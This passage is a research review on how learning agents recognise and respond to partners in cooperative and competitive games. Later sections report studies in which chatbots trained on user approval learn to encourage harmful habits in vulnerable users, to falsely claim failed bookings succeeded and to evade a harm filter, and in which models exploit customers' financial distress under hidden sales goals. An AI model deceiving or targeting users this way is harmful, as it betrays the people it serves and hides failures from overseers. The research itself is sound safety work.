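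When each training partner follows one fixed convention, an agent has no reason to look for this difference, because it does best to identify the convention and follow it at once. Sriraman and colleagues therefore developed ConventionPlay, which adds partners who can follow several conventions but not all of them.

The researchers first train rigid agents by self-play and group them into conventions by how well they score with one another. They then train followers, each as the best response to agents from a limited selection of these conventions. Finally, they train the ego agent with both the rigid agents and the followers. The ego agent doesn't know in advance whether its partner is rigid or a follower, or which conventions a follower can use.

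They tested it in three cooperative games. In a repeated matching game, two players try to choose the same action out of eight in each of 20 rounds. In a rendezvous game, the players have to meet at one of six landmarks. In a manufacturing game called Task-Relay, the players build an object by one of five routes, handing it back and forth and changing tools.

When a rigid partner stuck to the least valuable convention in the matching game, most agents trained with other methods adopted that convention within 1 to 3 steps. The ConventionPlay agent spent 3 to 6 steps trying to move its partner to a better one before adopting it too. Since the game was the same, the difference came from training. The "task" that decides whether an agent tests its partner must therefore include its training partners as well as the rules of the game.

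This delay can be worthwhile. Suppose a partner's current convention earns the agent 0.25 points a round and a better one earns 1. If the agent follows its partner for 20 rounds, it earns 5 points. If it spends 4 of those rounds earning nothing while it tries the better convention, it earns 16 with a partner who switches and 4 with one who doesn't. Testing therefore loses 1 point with a rigid partner and gains 11 with an adaptable one, so it is worthwhile if more than one partner in twelve can switch.

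Sriraman and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They reported that, when conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay lost 0 to 5% with rigid partners and gained 10 to 50% with adaptive ones. The table gives average scores, as percentages of the game's highest possible return, for the versions in which every convention had a different value. The adaptive partners in the table are new followers that the researchers trained for the test. Many partners can't follow the best convention, so even a perfect agent would score below 100.

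| Game and partners | Fictitious co-play | Best other method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, rigid | 37.4 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching, adaptive | 24.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous, rigid | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous, adaptive | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, rigid | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptive | 14.5 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

These results are for one of the two ways the researchers tried grouping conventions, and the quoted ranges are approximate. In this table, ConventionPlay loses nothing with rigid partners outside the matching game. But in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, it scored 74.3 with rigid partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. Its lead over the best alternative with adaptive partners in the matching game is also a little under 10%.

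The result also depended on how long partners could adapt. In one test, Sriraman and colleagues let partners adapt for a set number of steps, after which the partners repeated their last action for the rest of the game. When partners stopped adapting early, the ConventionPlay agent scored up to 5% below the leading alternatives, about the same as with rigid partners. Its advantage grew the longer partners kept adapting. This illustrates the third condition, because learning that a partner can change is of little use if it will soon stop changing.

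Some of the advantage probably doesn't depend on finding a more valuable convention. When all conventions in the matching game were worth the same, ConventionPlay still scored 85.5 with the newly trained followers, compared with 72.0 for the best alternative. The agent may have been better at finding a convention that its partner could follow, or more willing to commit to one. In Task-Relay, other methods often left both players waiting for each other to choose a route. Committing first would break that deadlock even if the agent recognised nothing about its partner, as with Biswas and colleagues' agent.

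ConventionPlay also had some help recognising its partners. During training, the network that estimated the agent's future rewards had to predict which partner the agent was playing with as well. The researchers did this for every agent they trained as a best response to a population, so it doesn't explain ConventionPlay's lead over methods such as fictitious co-play. But it's unclear whether the agent would have learned to test its partners from the game's rewards alone.

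## What agents recognise partners by: labels, behaviour and private signals

The adaptable partners in ConventionPlay had no visible markers, so the agent could identify them only by how they responded. In other settings, partners also differ in appearance, and an agent may learn to judge them by that because it can see it immediately and without needing memory. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for choosing people by an easily visible trait because, in the chooser's experience, that trait goes with a quality that is harder to see.

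### The boat race

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built their rowing game in 2021 to study when learning agents do this. Each episode has two or eight races, and before each one the six players have 65 steps to walk around and choose a partner. Once in the boat, a rower can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. Flailing has only a 10% chance of moving the boat at each step, and it takes half a point from a partner who is paddling. Apples on the far bank reward a quick crossing, so two paddlers do best, but a rower whose partner flails does better by flailing too.

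The partners were bots that the researchers had trained either to paddle or to flail. Each bot was also purple or teal. An agent's training community always contained 20 bots, with ten paddlers and ten flailers, and ten bots of each colour. Only the match between colour and rowing varied:

| | Purple | Teal |
|---|---|---|
| Paddlers | n | 10 − n |
| Flailers | 10 − n | n |

Colour does not predict how a bot rows when n is 5, but when n is 10, every purple bot paddles and every teal bot flails. The researchers trained agents in all 11 communities, from n = 0 to n = 10, using two learning algorithms, each with and without memory. In each episode, the agent met five bots from its community.

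Every agent therefore trained with the same mix of good and bad rowers. If varied behaviour among partners were enough to teach agents to judge partners by behaviour, agents in all 11 communities should have learned to do so equally well.

For the test, each agent played 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour and rowing were unrelated. The researchers counted how often it shared a boat with each kind of bot. Write P with two subscripts for these counts, the first for colour (p or t) and the second for conduct (c for a cooperator, who paddles, and d for a defector, who flails). The *discrimination index* is

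D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

The first two terms measure how unevenly the agent chose between colours, and the last two how unevenly it chose between paddlers and flailers. In 50 races, one from each episode, an agent that always chose purple partners would sit with about 25 paddlers and 25 flailers, so D would be 25 + 25 − 0 − 0 = 50. An agent that always chose paddlers, whatever their colour, would get −50. The preferred kind of partner isn't always available, so in simulations D usually fell between 28 and 48 for an agent that chose only by colour. For an agent choosing at random, it fell between −10 and 10.

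An agent can score zero on the index and still strongly prefer one colour. An agent that sat only with purple paddlers would score 50 + 0 − 50 − 0 = 0, because its preferences for colour and for conduct cancel out.

| Races per episode | Memory | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | no | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

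Agents with memory relied on colour less in the last race than in the first, while agents without memory relied on it more. Longer episodes also reduced the index of reliance on colour. For agents with memory and eight races, the index ended well inside the range for random choice. This doesn't mean that those agents ignored colour, because the figures appear to be averages over agents from all 11 communities. Agents from unbiased communities had a slightly negative index in the last race, whereas some from the most biased communities came close to choosing by colour alone.

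The index rose roughly in line with the bias in training. This surprised the researchers, since an agent that maximises its reward should always choose the better colour, however slight the advantage. They suggest that the agents were hedging, because a weak correlation often fails to hold among only five bots in an episode.

Agents that chose a partner by colour still reacted to that partner's behaviour afterwards. They mostly paddled, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that they flailed or stopped rowing when paired with a flailer. The evidence from the first race is weak, since the correlation between an agent's flailing and its partner's was 0.21 to 0.26 without memory and only 0.06 to 0.07 with it.

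### Why a reliable label makes conduct less worth watching

The researchers' payoff model helps to explain these results. Let R be the payoff from a race with a cooperator and S the payoff from a race with a defector. Let ρ be the probability that a partner chosen by colour cooperates. Over k races, an agent that always goes by colour earns

k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S)

An agent that goes by colour once, watches how everybody rows, and then chooses only cooperators earns

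(k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S

Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of watching:

(k − 1)(1 − ρ)(R − S)

With the payoffs that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use in their own illustration, R = 3 and S = 0, the gain is as follows.

| Chance that a partner of the better colour cooperates | Gain over 2 races | Gain over 8 races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

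When a partner's colour perfectly predicts its behaviour, training gives the agent no reason to watch what the partner does. If the agent later meets partners whose colour means nothing, it won't have learned to judge them by their behaviour. Something similar may have happened to Weis and colleagues' agents, which ended up defecting against each other when they were given information about their opponent in advance.

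The incentive can't be the whole explanation. In eight-race episodes with moderate bias, the agents had a good deal to gain by watching how individuals rowed, but they all behaved more like the player that goes only by colour than like one that remembers who rowed well. Colour was much easier to see than the badge that identified each individual, which was four small pixels that an agent had to read and remember from race to race.

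In mixed-partner training, the correlation between partners' labels and their behaviour matters, as does the variety of behaviour. Suppose an agent trains with copies of itself and with models of human players, and its input includes a "human" marker that is always accurate during training. Adding more human models would make the partners more varied but leave the marker just as reliable. To make the agent attend to behaviour, the designer would have to remove the marker or sometimes attach it to the wrong partner.

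### Telling a language model who it is playing

Experiments that label a language model's partner in the prompt measure how an already trained model responds to the label. They can't show that diverse training caused the response, because nobody varied the partners these models trained with.

The four models in *The AI in the Mirror* played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and each received 10 new points per round. In the two-player version, the pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally, so a player who contributed a point lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. Some prompts in this version falsely told the model that it was playing against itself. The prompt also told the model to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave neither instruction.

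The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt called the opponent by the model's own name instead of "another AI agent", in games where both players had the same instruction. In the first set of games, the researchers repeated the opponent's name every round and asked for the model's reasoning. In the second set, they reworded the prompt and did neither.

| Model | Collective, first set | Neutral, first set | Selfish, first set | Collective, second set | Neutral, second set | Selfish, second set |
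|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | 0.51 | 2.98 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | 0.47 | 3.25 | −0.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | 0.19 | 1.96 | 0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | 0.11 | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first set, the name made models with collective instructions less generous and models with selfish instructions more generous. It made little difference to models with neutral instructions. Most of the effect disappeared in the second set, but the researchers had changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear. In each set, only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions gave significant differences.

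The clearest evidence comes from the opening round, before the other player's moves can affect the models' choices. In the first set, all the models except Llama 4 already showed a difference of 2 to 3 points in that round, so the name alone changed their behaviour.

In a final set of games, each model actually played with three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4, with collective instructions, gave as much as 2.5 points more when told this, although the name had made it give slightly less in the two-player games. The models were evidently not following a fixed rule such as "be generous to copies".

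A label can also give a model grounds for predicting what its partner will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, after telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 80% similarity, where it cooperated in 70% of its choices, but it never cooperated at 100%.

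Some models reasoned that a score of 70% meant a 70% chance that the other player would make the same choice as them, and expected it to defect otherwise. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, cooperating is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and defecting is worth 0. By the same reasoning, cooperating is the better choice whenever the score is above 50%. The argument is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject it for that reason.

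If a similarity score predicts what the other player will do, it makes sense to respond to it. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. Gemini and two other models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. These models were reacting to the mention of similarity, whether or not it was informative about their partner.

In some tasks, the partner's label hardly affects the outcome. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version the two players succeeded if their answers matched, and in another if they differed. The prompt described the other player as an identical copy or as "another person". The label considerably changed what the models wrote about their partner, but on average it had little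 effect on how often the answers matched.

The view that the task decides whether recognising a partner is useful may explain this. A model trying to match its partner should probably name a famous city whether the partner is a copy or a person, so it has no need to change its answer when it knows which it is. The match rate did depend on who the partner actually was. Copies of the same model matched 72% of the time when they were trying to, compared with 31% for pairs of people, and pairs of different models matched less often than copies did.

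### Signals that agents invent

Agents can also learn to recognise partners by signals that no designer gave them. This happens with one method for making partners more varied. It trains partners one after another and rewards each new one for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with existing partners.

The idea is sensible because two cooks may take different routes to the same pot but divide the work in the same way, and a population gains little from having both. A low score in cross-play seems to be a better sign that two partners follow different conventions. For a new policy π, and the existing policy π* that works best with it, training looks for

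max over π of J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*)

where α sets how much the new policy gains by failing with π*.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents exploit this objective. At the start of a game, one cook puts a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook has learned to pick the plate up, but any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there, the first cook spoils the rest of the game, for instance by doing nothing. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening move a *handshake*.

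Suppose a new cook follows the same convention as an existing one and scores 200 both with its copy and with the existing cook. With α at 1, its objective is 200 − 200 = 0. If it learns a really different convention, it might score 200 with its copy and 80 with the existing cook, which gives an objective of 120. If it keeps the old convention and adds a handshake that lowers its score by 5 points, it scores 195 with its copy and can hold its score with the existing cook to 0. That gives an objective of 195, so training favours the handshake over a new convention.

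Such a cook sorts partners into two types: its own copy and everyone else. In ordinary population training, an agent gains by identifying its partner only if that helps the two of them work together. Here, the objective rewards recognition directly, because the sign of the reward depends on who the partner is. A handshake is behaviour in the game, so a label-blind policy can use one, but like a name badge, it doesn't show how well the partner cooks. The cook doesn't always need memory to recognise the handshake, because it can see where the plate is.

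Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured the sabotage. In Hanabi, two players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero. For each of four existing agents, Cui and colleagues trained new agents to play well with copies of themselves and badly with that existing agent. In a quarter of the training games, the new agent played with the existing one, and the new agent's reward was reversed.

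The new agents scored almost 24 with copies of themselves and close to zero with the agents they had trained against. In those failed games, they played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that hints had already shown to be unplayable. They also played about 1.6 such cards per game with agents they had not met in training. They had learned to detect whether their partner was a copy, and they treated all other partners as opponents.

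Even repeated runs of the same method produced different private signals. Cui and colleagues separately trained new agents to fail with the same existing agent. When they paired these new agents with each other, the average score was between 0.6 and 6.2, depending on the existing agent.

A population like this is a poor training set for an ego agent. The best response to a saboteur is to perform its handshake, if the ego agent can discover it, but that handshake is useless with any other partner.

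### Making the signals useless

Handshakes work because an agent can tell from the game so far whether it will gain from success or from failure. The remedies all prevent the agent from making that inference.

Sarkar and colleagues' method is *mixed play*. In some training games, the program picks a random moment. Until then, it draws the moves at random from self-play and cross-play, and the agent learns nothing from them. From that moment on, the agent plays with its copy and earns the normal reward. It may therefore find the plate untouched in a game where it will gain by cooperating. If it spoils that game, it lowers its own score. The full objective adds the mixed-play return, J_M, with a weight β:

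max over π of J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · J_M(π, π*)

The researchers tested the weight in Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line of five places. Both must move at every step, and they score by landing on the same place. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is an obvious form of sabotage. The table shows how a second convention performed after the researchers trained a first.

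| Weight β | Score with own copy | Score with first convention | Games with first convention where a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

Even a small weight stopped players from stepping off, but at a weight of 0.25 the agent still made poor moves to keep its cross-play score down. At 0.5, it played perfectly with its copy. A weight of 1 was too high. The pair scored perfectly in 24% of games with the first convention, so the second convention had partly become a repeat of the first.

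Cui and colleagues' remedy, *ADVERSITY*, relies on Hanabi's hidden cards. At each training step, the program chooses again whether to treat the partner as the agent's copy or as the existing agent, and reverses the reward if it is the existing agent. It also replaces the hidden cards with newly guessed ones that fit what the agent has seen, assuming the chosen partner made all the earlier moves. The same history can therefore lead to either kind of reward, and the agent can't tell from it which to expect. The agent can still do well by choosing moves that its copy will understand and the existing agent will misread, which requires a convention different from the existing agent's.

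ADVERSITY agents knowingly played only 0.05 to 0.10 unplayable cards per game, about as often as an ordinary agent takes bad risks when playing with a copy of itself. Their failures were also more selective. One agent, trained to be incompatible with a player that prefers hints about number, scored 2.2 with that player but 19.8 with one that prefers hints about colour. The corresponding agent trained without ADVERSITY scored 0 and 1.1 with the same two players. ADVERSITY needs a lot of computing power, and Sarkar and colleagues point out that it can't work in games like the original Overcooked, which have no hidden facts to reinterpret.

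Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, replace mixed play with simulated self-play. They start from positions that arose in cross-play and use a program that can predict how the game will continue from any position. The agent may then gain by cooperating in every one of these positions. Gessler and colleagues similarly used self-play from stored states to prepare agents for unfamiliar kitchens.

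Loo and colleagues measured sabotage in a game where two particles must meet at one of four points and leaving the area ends the game. They trained eight agents with each method. Without a remedy, 59% of cross-play games ended early. Mixed play reduced this to 9%, nearly all of it from the last two agents, and simulated self-play reduced it to 1.1%. But agents trained with simulated self-play scored lower with their own copies than mixed-play agents did (21.5 compared with 30.7).

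In that test the program calculated the motion of the particles exactly. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues used a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the game will continue. They did not measure sabotage there because it is hard to define in a complex game. The agents delivered an average of 12.4 dishes with copies of themselves and 0.4 with one another. Loo and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of diversity, but handshakes would produce the same gap, and Cui and colleagues treated near-zero scores with almost every partner as a warning. The results are most suspicious in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did equally well with copies and with strangers. Convention therefore seems to matter little there, yet Loo and colleagues' agents delivered 18.3 dishes with copies and only 0.8 with one another. They may have learned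 incompatible roles, but the scores don't rule out sabotage.

It's also uncertain how much an ego agent gains when its training partners stop sabotaging. Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on conventions produced with mixed play and another on conventions produced without it. In Coordination Ring tests with 25 people, the first agent averaged 3.68 and the second 2.48. Loo and colleagues tested their ego agents with unfamiliar artificial partners and found no such benefit. The agent trained with mixed-play partners averaged 5.1 dishes, while one whose training partners had no protection against sabotage averaged 5.7. Some of the test partners had also been trained without protection, which may have favoured the second agent, but that agent also did slightly better with the mixed-play partners, delivering 6.4 dishes to the first agent's 6.3.

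## What happens when interests conflict

In a cooperative kitchen, both cooks gain when one works out what the other is like. When players have separate payoffs, an agent can use that knowledge to take more for itself. A small bargaining game shows when this leaves the other player worse off.

### Splitting ten points

In the *Nash demand game*, two players each demand a share of a fixed sum without knowing the other's demand. Both get what they asked for if the sum covers the two demands, and nothing if it doesn't. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version in which language models share 100 tokens. As an illustration, suppose there are 10 points and each player can demand 4, 5 or 6. One third of partners always demand 4, one third 5, and one third 6. The table shows what the ego agent earns.

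| Agent's demand | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that can't tell partners apart should demand 4 every time. An agent that recognises the three types demands 6 from partners who demand 4, 5 from those who demand 5, and 4 from those who demand 6, and averages 5. It gains 2 extra points from the partners who demand least and none from those who demand most.

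The yielding partners don't lose anything yet, because they ask for 4 and get 4 either way, and the agent takes points that nobody had claimed. But a partner who faces this agent always gets what it demands, so a partner who can learn will start demanding 6. Once they all do, the agent is back to earning 4. An agent that demanded 5 from everyone would earn only 3.33 with the fixed partners, but partners who learned would settle on 5, so it would earn 5 with them. When partners can adjust, an agent may do better by not adapting to them. Weis and colleagues' agents were open to extortion for much the same reason.

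Labels change the result. Suppose each partner demands either 4 or 6 and is accurately labelled "human" or "AI agent". Among humans, 80% demand 4, while 80% of AI agents demand 6.

| Partner | Agent demands 4 | Agent demands 5 | Agent demands 6 | Best demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled human | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Labelled AI agent | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| No labels, equal numbers | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

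With labels, the agent asks humans for 6 and AI agents for 4, and this time humans lose. Without labels, humans average 4.4 points, because four fifths of them get 4 and the fifth who demand 6 get 6. With labels, those who demand 6 clash with the agent and get nothing, which lowers the human average to 3.2. The agent gains 0.8 points per human, less than the 1.2 that humans lose on average.

If the agent instead knew what each human had demanded before, it would demand 6 from some and 4 from the others. It would earn 5.6 on average, and humans would still average 4.4. The humans' loss therefore comes from the agent judging them by a label that is right only 80% of the time. Recognising these humans by their past demands doesn't reduce their earnings, at least until they realise that they could earn more by demanding more.

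### A chatbot that learns whom to mislead

The demand game assumes that an agent will find the partners who yield. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model learns to find such partners when it is rewarded for user approval. This reward conflicts with the interests of some users because they approve of advice that harms them.

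The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as if users had given it a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

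The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drug use. In another, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they raised political topics. When every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

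In real therapy-like conversations, many people would presumably prefer honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. Most rated sound advice higher, while a vulnerable minority rated approval of their habit higher. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes on vulnerable users mentioned traits such as relying too much on the therapist or being easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving normally with the other 98%. It also replied differently to two users who were almost identical except for these traits.

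Training would normally remove a habit that earns reward with so few users, but with the notes, the chatbot can use it only with those users. The chatbot also gets the notes before the conversation starts, so it gives up no reward to find out what kind of user it has.

The chatbot could use the notes as labels even when their content had nothing to do with vulnerability. In one variant, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

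They also tested whether the chatbot could recognise users by their behaviour. When they removed the notes and left only subtle hints in what users wrote, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the two kinds of user after one message but had no trouble after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of user started with the same message, so the chatbot had to rely on their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

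Half of the users in these variants were vulnerable, which makes it easier to learn to recognise them by their conduct. Suppose encouraging a habit gains as much with a vulnerable user as it loses with anyone else. If half of users are vulnerable, any evidence of vulnerability makes the attempt worthwhile. If only 2% are, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely to come from a vulnerable user as from another. Notes can easily be that informative, but a couple of messages may not be. The 2% result therefore shows that a model can learn to target a rare group by its label, but not that it would find so rare a group from conversation alone.

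### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

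Standard benchmarks for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, didn't reveal the problem either. Scores often barely changed after training, and the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. A test can't trigger targeted behaviour if its prompts lack the cue for it. Safety examples improved some of these scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful, so they could give developers false confidence.

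The obvious objection is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, offers them some support. It found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and its developers concluded that models of user feedback were unsuitable as a direct training target. This is evidence that real feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that training on it teaches a model to target particular users.

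A different source of feedback, such as paid annotators, may also help. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adjust them to the individual. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, using the version that most of 20 simulated people preferred. These models didn't know who would read a given message either, so they couldn't target anyone.

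Harmful content still increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. For example, one model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although another model's rate fell. Hiding the audience's identity prevents targeting, but it doesn't remove the reward for misleading people. Hiding the identity may make the misleading content easier to catch, because the model misleads everyone in the same way.

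### Targeting in current models

More recent models may exploit vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a sales goal in a company's instructions to its assistant and tested 15 models. In one of the 540 scenarios, an airline customer chooses between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The researchers first checked which option each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other.

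Each customer's message also disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or a matched opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". If e is the share of replies that use this disclosure to push the customer, the measure of targeting is

(e_goal, vulnerable − e_no goal, vulnerable) − (e_goal, control − e_no goal, control)

This swap test changes the disclosure but keeps the question and the goal the same. A positive result means the goal makes the model exploit the vulnerability more than its opposite.

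Fourteen of the models pushed the company's goal, and 12 of them used customers' financial strain or distress to do it. Across the nine open models, the targeting measure was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so the models made more use of customers' claims to be knowledgeable. Two GPT models did not significantly target financial strain or distress. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies but was less likely to exploit financial strain than its opposite. The newest Gemini model had two of the largest effects, at 21.6 points for financial strain and 19.4 for distress.

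These results show that many models can already turn a stated weakness into a sales argument when the prompt gives them a reason to. They can't show that training on user feedback causes targeting, because the goal came from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, but they describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from GPT-4o. When the model had a hidden objective, the odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and people still rated the adviser as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also studied real people, in three countries, making decisions about health, finance and public policy. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that a model's readiness to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

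The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so part of the effect seems to come from personal conversation in general rather than from information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout.

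Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the cause in three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, which counts against the idea that people in general reward flattery. The result is less of a problem for Williams and colleagues, because a 2% minority would hardly affect such averages.

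### Reciprocity

An agent that treats everyone alike can't single out vulnerable partners, so these results might lead a designer to want one. But it can protect itself from exploiters only by refusing to cooperate with anyone.

The loss from this is easy to calculate for the Prisoner's Dilemma with Weis and colleagues' payoffs. Suppose some partners play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move, while the others always defect. The table shows the agent's average total over 100 rounds.

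| Partners who play tit-for-tat | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −60 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 80% | 60 | 1.6 | 79.8 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 point to each defector in the first round and cooperates throughout with everyone else. Over T rounds, it beats constant defection if more than 1/(T − 1) of its partners reciprocate, which is about 1% here. So even an agent that expects to meet mostly defectors has good reason to watch what its partner does.

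This is a strong argument against ignoring a partner's conduct, but it doesn't support using labels. Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move, so it needs neither a list of partner types nor information about whether the partner is a human or a copy of itself.

Tit-for-tat and the recognising agent in the demand game both respond to their partner's conduct, but partners do best against tit-for-tat by cooperating and against the demand-game agent by refusing to give way. An agent can therefore make its partners more cooperative or more stubborn, depending on how it responds to their conduct.

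In complex games, it's harder to tell whether a partner is cooperating, because cooperation may consist of many small actions spread over time. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents for such games that start by cooperating, respond to exploitation and try to return to cooperation afterwards. The agents learn a cooperative and a selfish way of playing, then switch between them according to how the partner behaves.

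An agent may not see everything its partner does, so Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, had agents judge partners only by the agents' own past rewards. If those rewards are roughly what cooperation should bring, the agent keeps cooperating. The paper shows that this works in a large class of games but has limits. A partner who means well but is unlucky can look like a defector, so an agent sometimes has to consider intentions as well as results.

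Reciprocity can also change how selfish partners learn. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained reciprocating agents alongside selfish ones in groups of two and five, and the groups reached more cooperative outcomes. Language models already seem able to reciprocate to some degree. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies, they did at least as well as the best, such as tit-for-tat (*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, 2025). They also detected when an opponent changed strategy partway through, though they adapted more slowly than people did.

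### One partner model, two uses

In recent work, the same model of a partner supports both cooperation and attack. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees only its own rewards. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it could take, then estimates the partner's payoff as what it would earn itself if the two swapped places.

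Let Q(a, b) be the agent's expected return when it plays a and its partner plays b, and let b̂ be the response it predicts to a. The agent learns one policy from each of these values:

cooperative: Q(a, b̂) + α · Q(b̂, a)

defecting: Q(a, b̂) − α · Q(b̂, a)

The weight α sets how much the partner's payoff counts. Each formula can have a different weight, but the prediction is the same and only the sign changes. The table applies the formulas to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both weights set to 1.

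| Predicted response | Cooperative value of cooperating | Cooperative value of defecting | Defecting value of cooperating | Defecting value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

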